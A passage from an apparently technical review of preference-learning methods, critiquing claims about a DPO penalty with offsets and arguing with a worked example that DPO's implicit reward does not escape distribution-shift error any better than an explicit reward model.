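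These gains are large but may not come from the proposed mechanism. The penalty is zero only when the gradients of the training responses' log-probabilities, weighted by the offsets, sum to zero. A model with 8 billion parameters has far more parameters than there are training responses, so these gradients are almost certainly linearly independent, in which case the penalty is zero only if every offset is zero. The offsets can have an effect only because the penalty is finite. They may then account for part of each label and weaken the training signal, as label smoothing does.

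Misspecification also doesn't readily make the average reward rise and then fall. Misspecification determines where training ends, and in the one-parameter example the average reward moves steadily in one direction. A model with more parameters could learn helpful comparisons first and harmful compromises later, but neither paper shows this.

### Whether an implicit reward avoids distribution shift

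Some researchers see the lack of a separate reward model as an advantage. RLHF relies on its reward model to judge responses unlike those in the model's training data, which Azar and colleagues say DPO avoids. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, go further, writing that explicit reward models suffer from distribution shift, while DPO's implicit reward "remains inherently aligned with the policy throughout optimization".

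The implicit reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities, so in one sense the two always agree by definition. A policy trained with RLHF, by contrast, can move far from the responses its fixed reward model was trained on. Qi and colleagues assert this benefit of the implicit reward in passing but do not test it, and the reward can agree with the policy and still be wrong.

Song and colleagues' example shows the difference. The policy extrapolates from a comparison of y1 and y2 to y3, which was never compared with anything. Suppose y2 is worth 5.5 and y3 is worth 0. When training starts, with β = 1, y2 and y3 have equal implicit rewards, so the gap between them is wrong by 5.5. When the log odds of y2 over y1 reach 2, the implicit reward of y3 is 2 higher than that of y2, and the error is 7.5. At log odds of 4.5, the error is 10. The implicit reward changes with the policy at every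 step and becomes less accurate as it does. An explicit reward model that is linear in the same features would end with the same error of 10, so neither method avoids the problem.

The implicit reward changes during offline training only because the policy keeps fitting the old comparisons. Lin and colleagues' test with new responses to familiar prompts comes closest to checking the claim directly, and it found the explicit reward model more accurate than the implicit reward. Its responses came from Llama-3 models, not from the DPO policy itself. Repeating the test with responses sampled at several points in a DPO run would show whether the implicit reward becomes less accurate on the policy's own output as the win rate falls.
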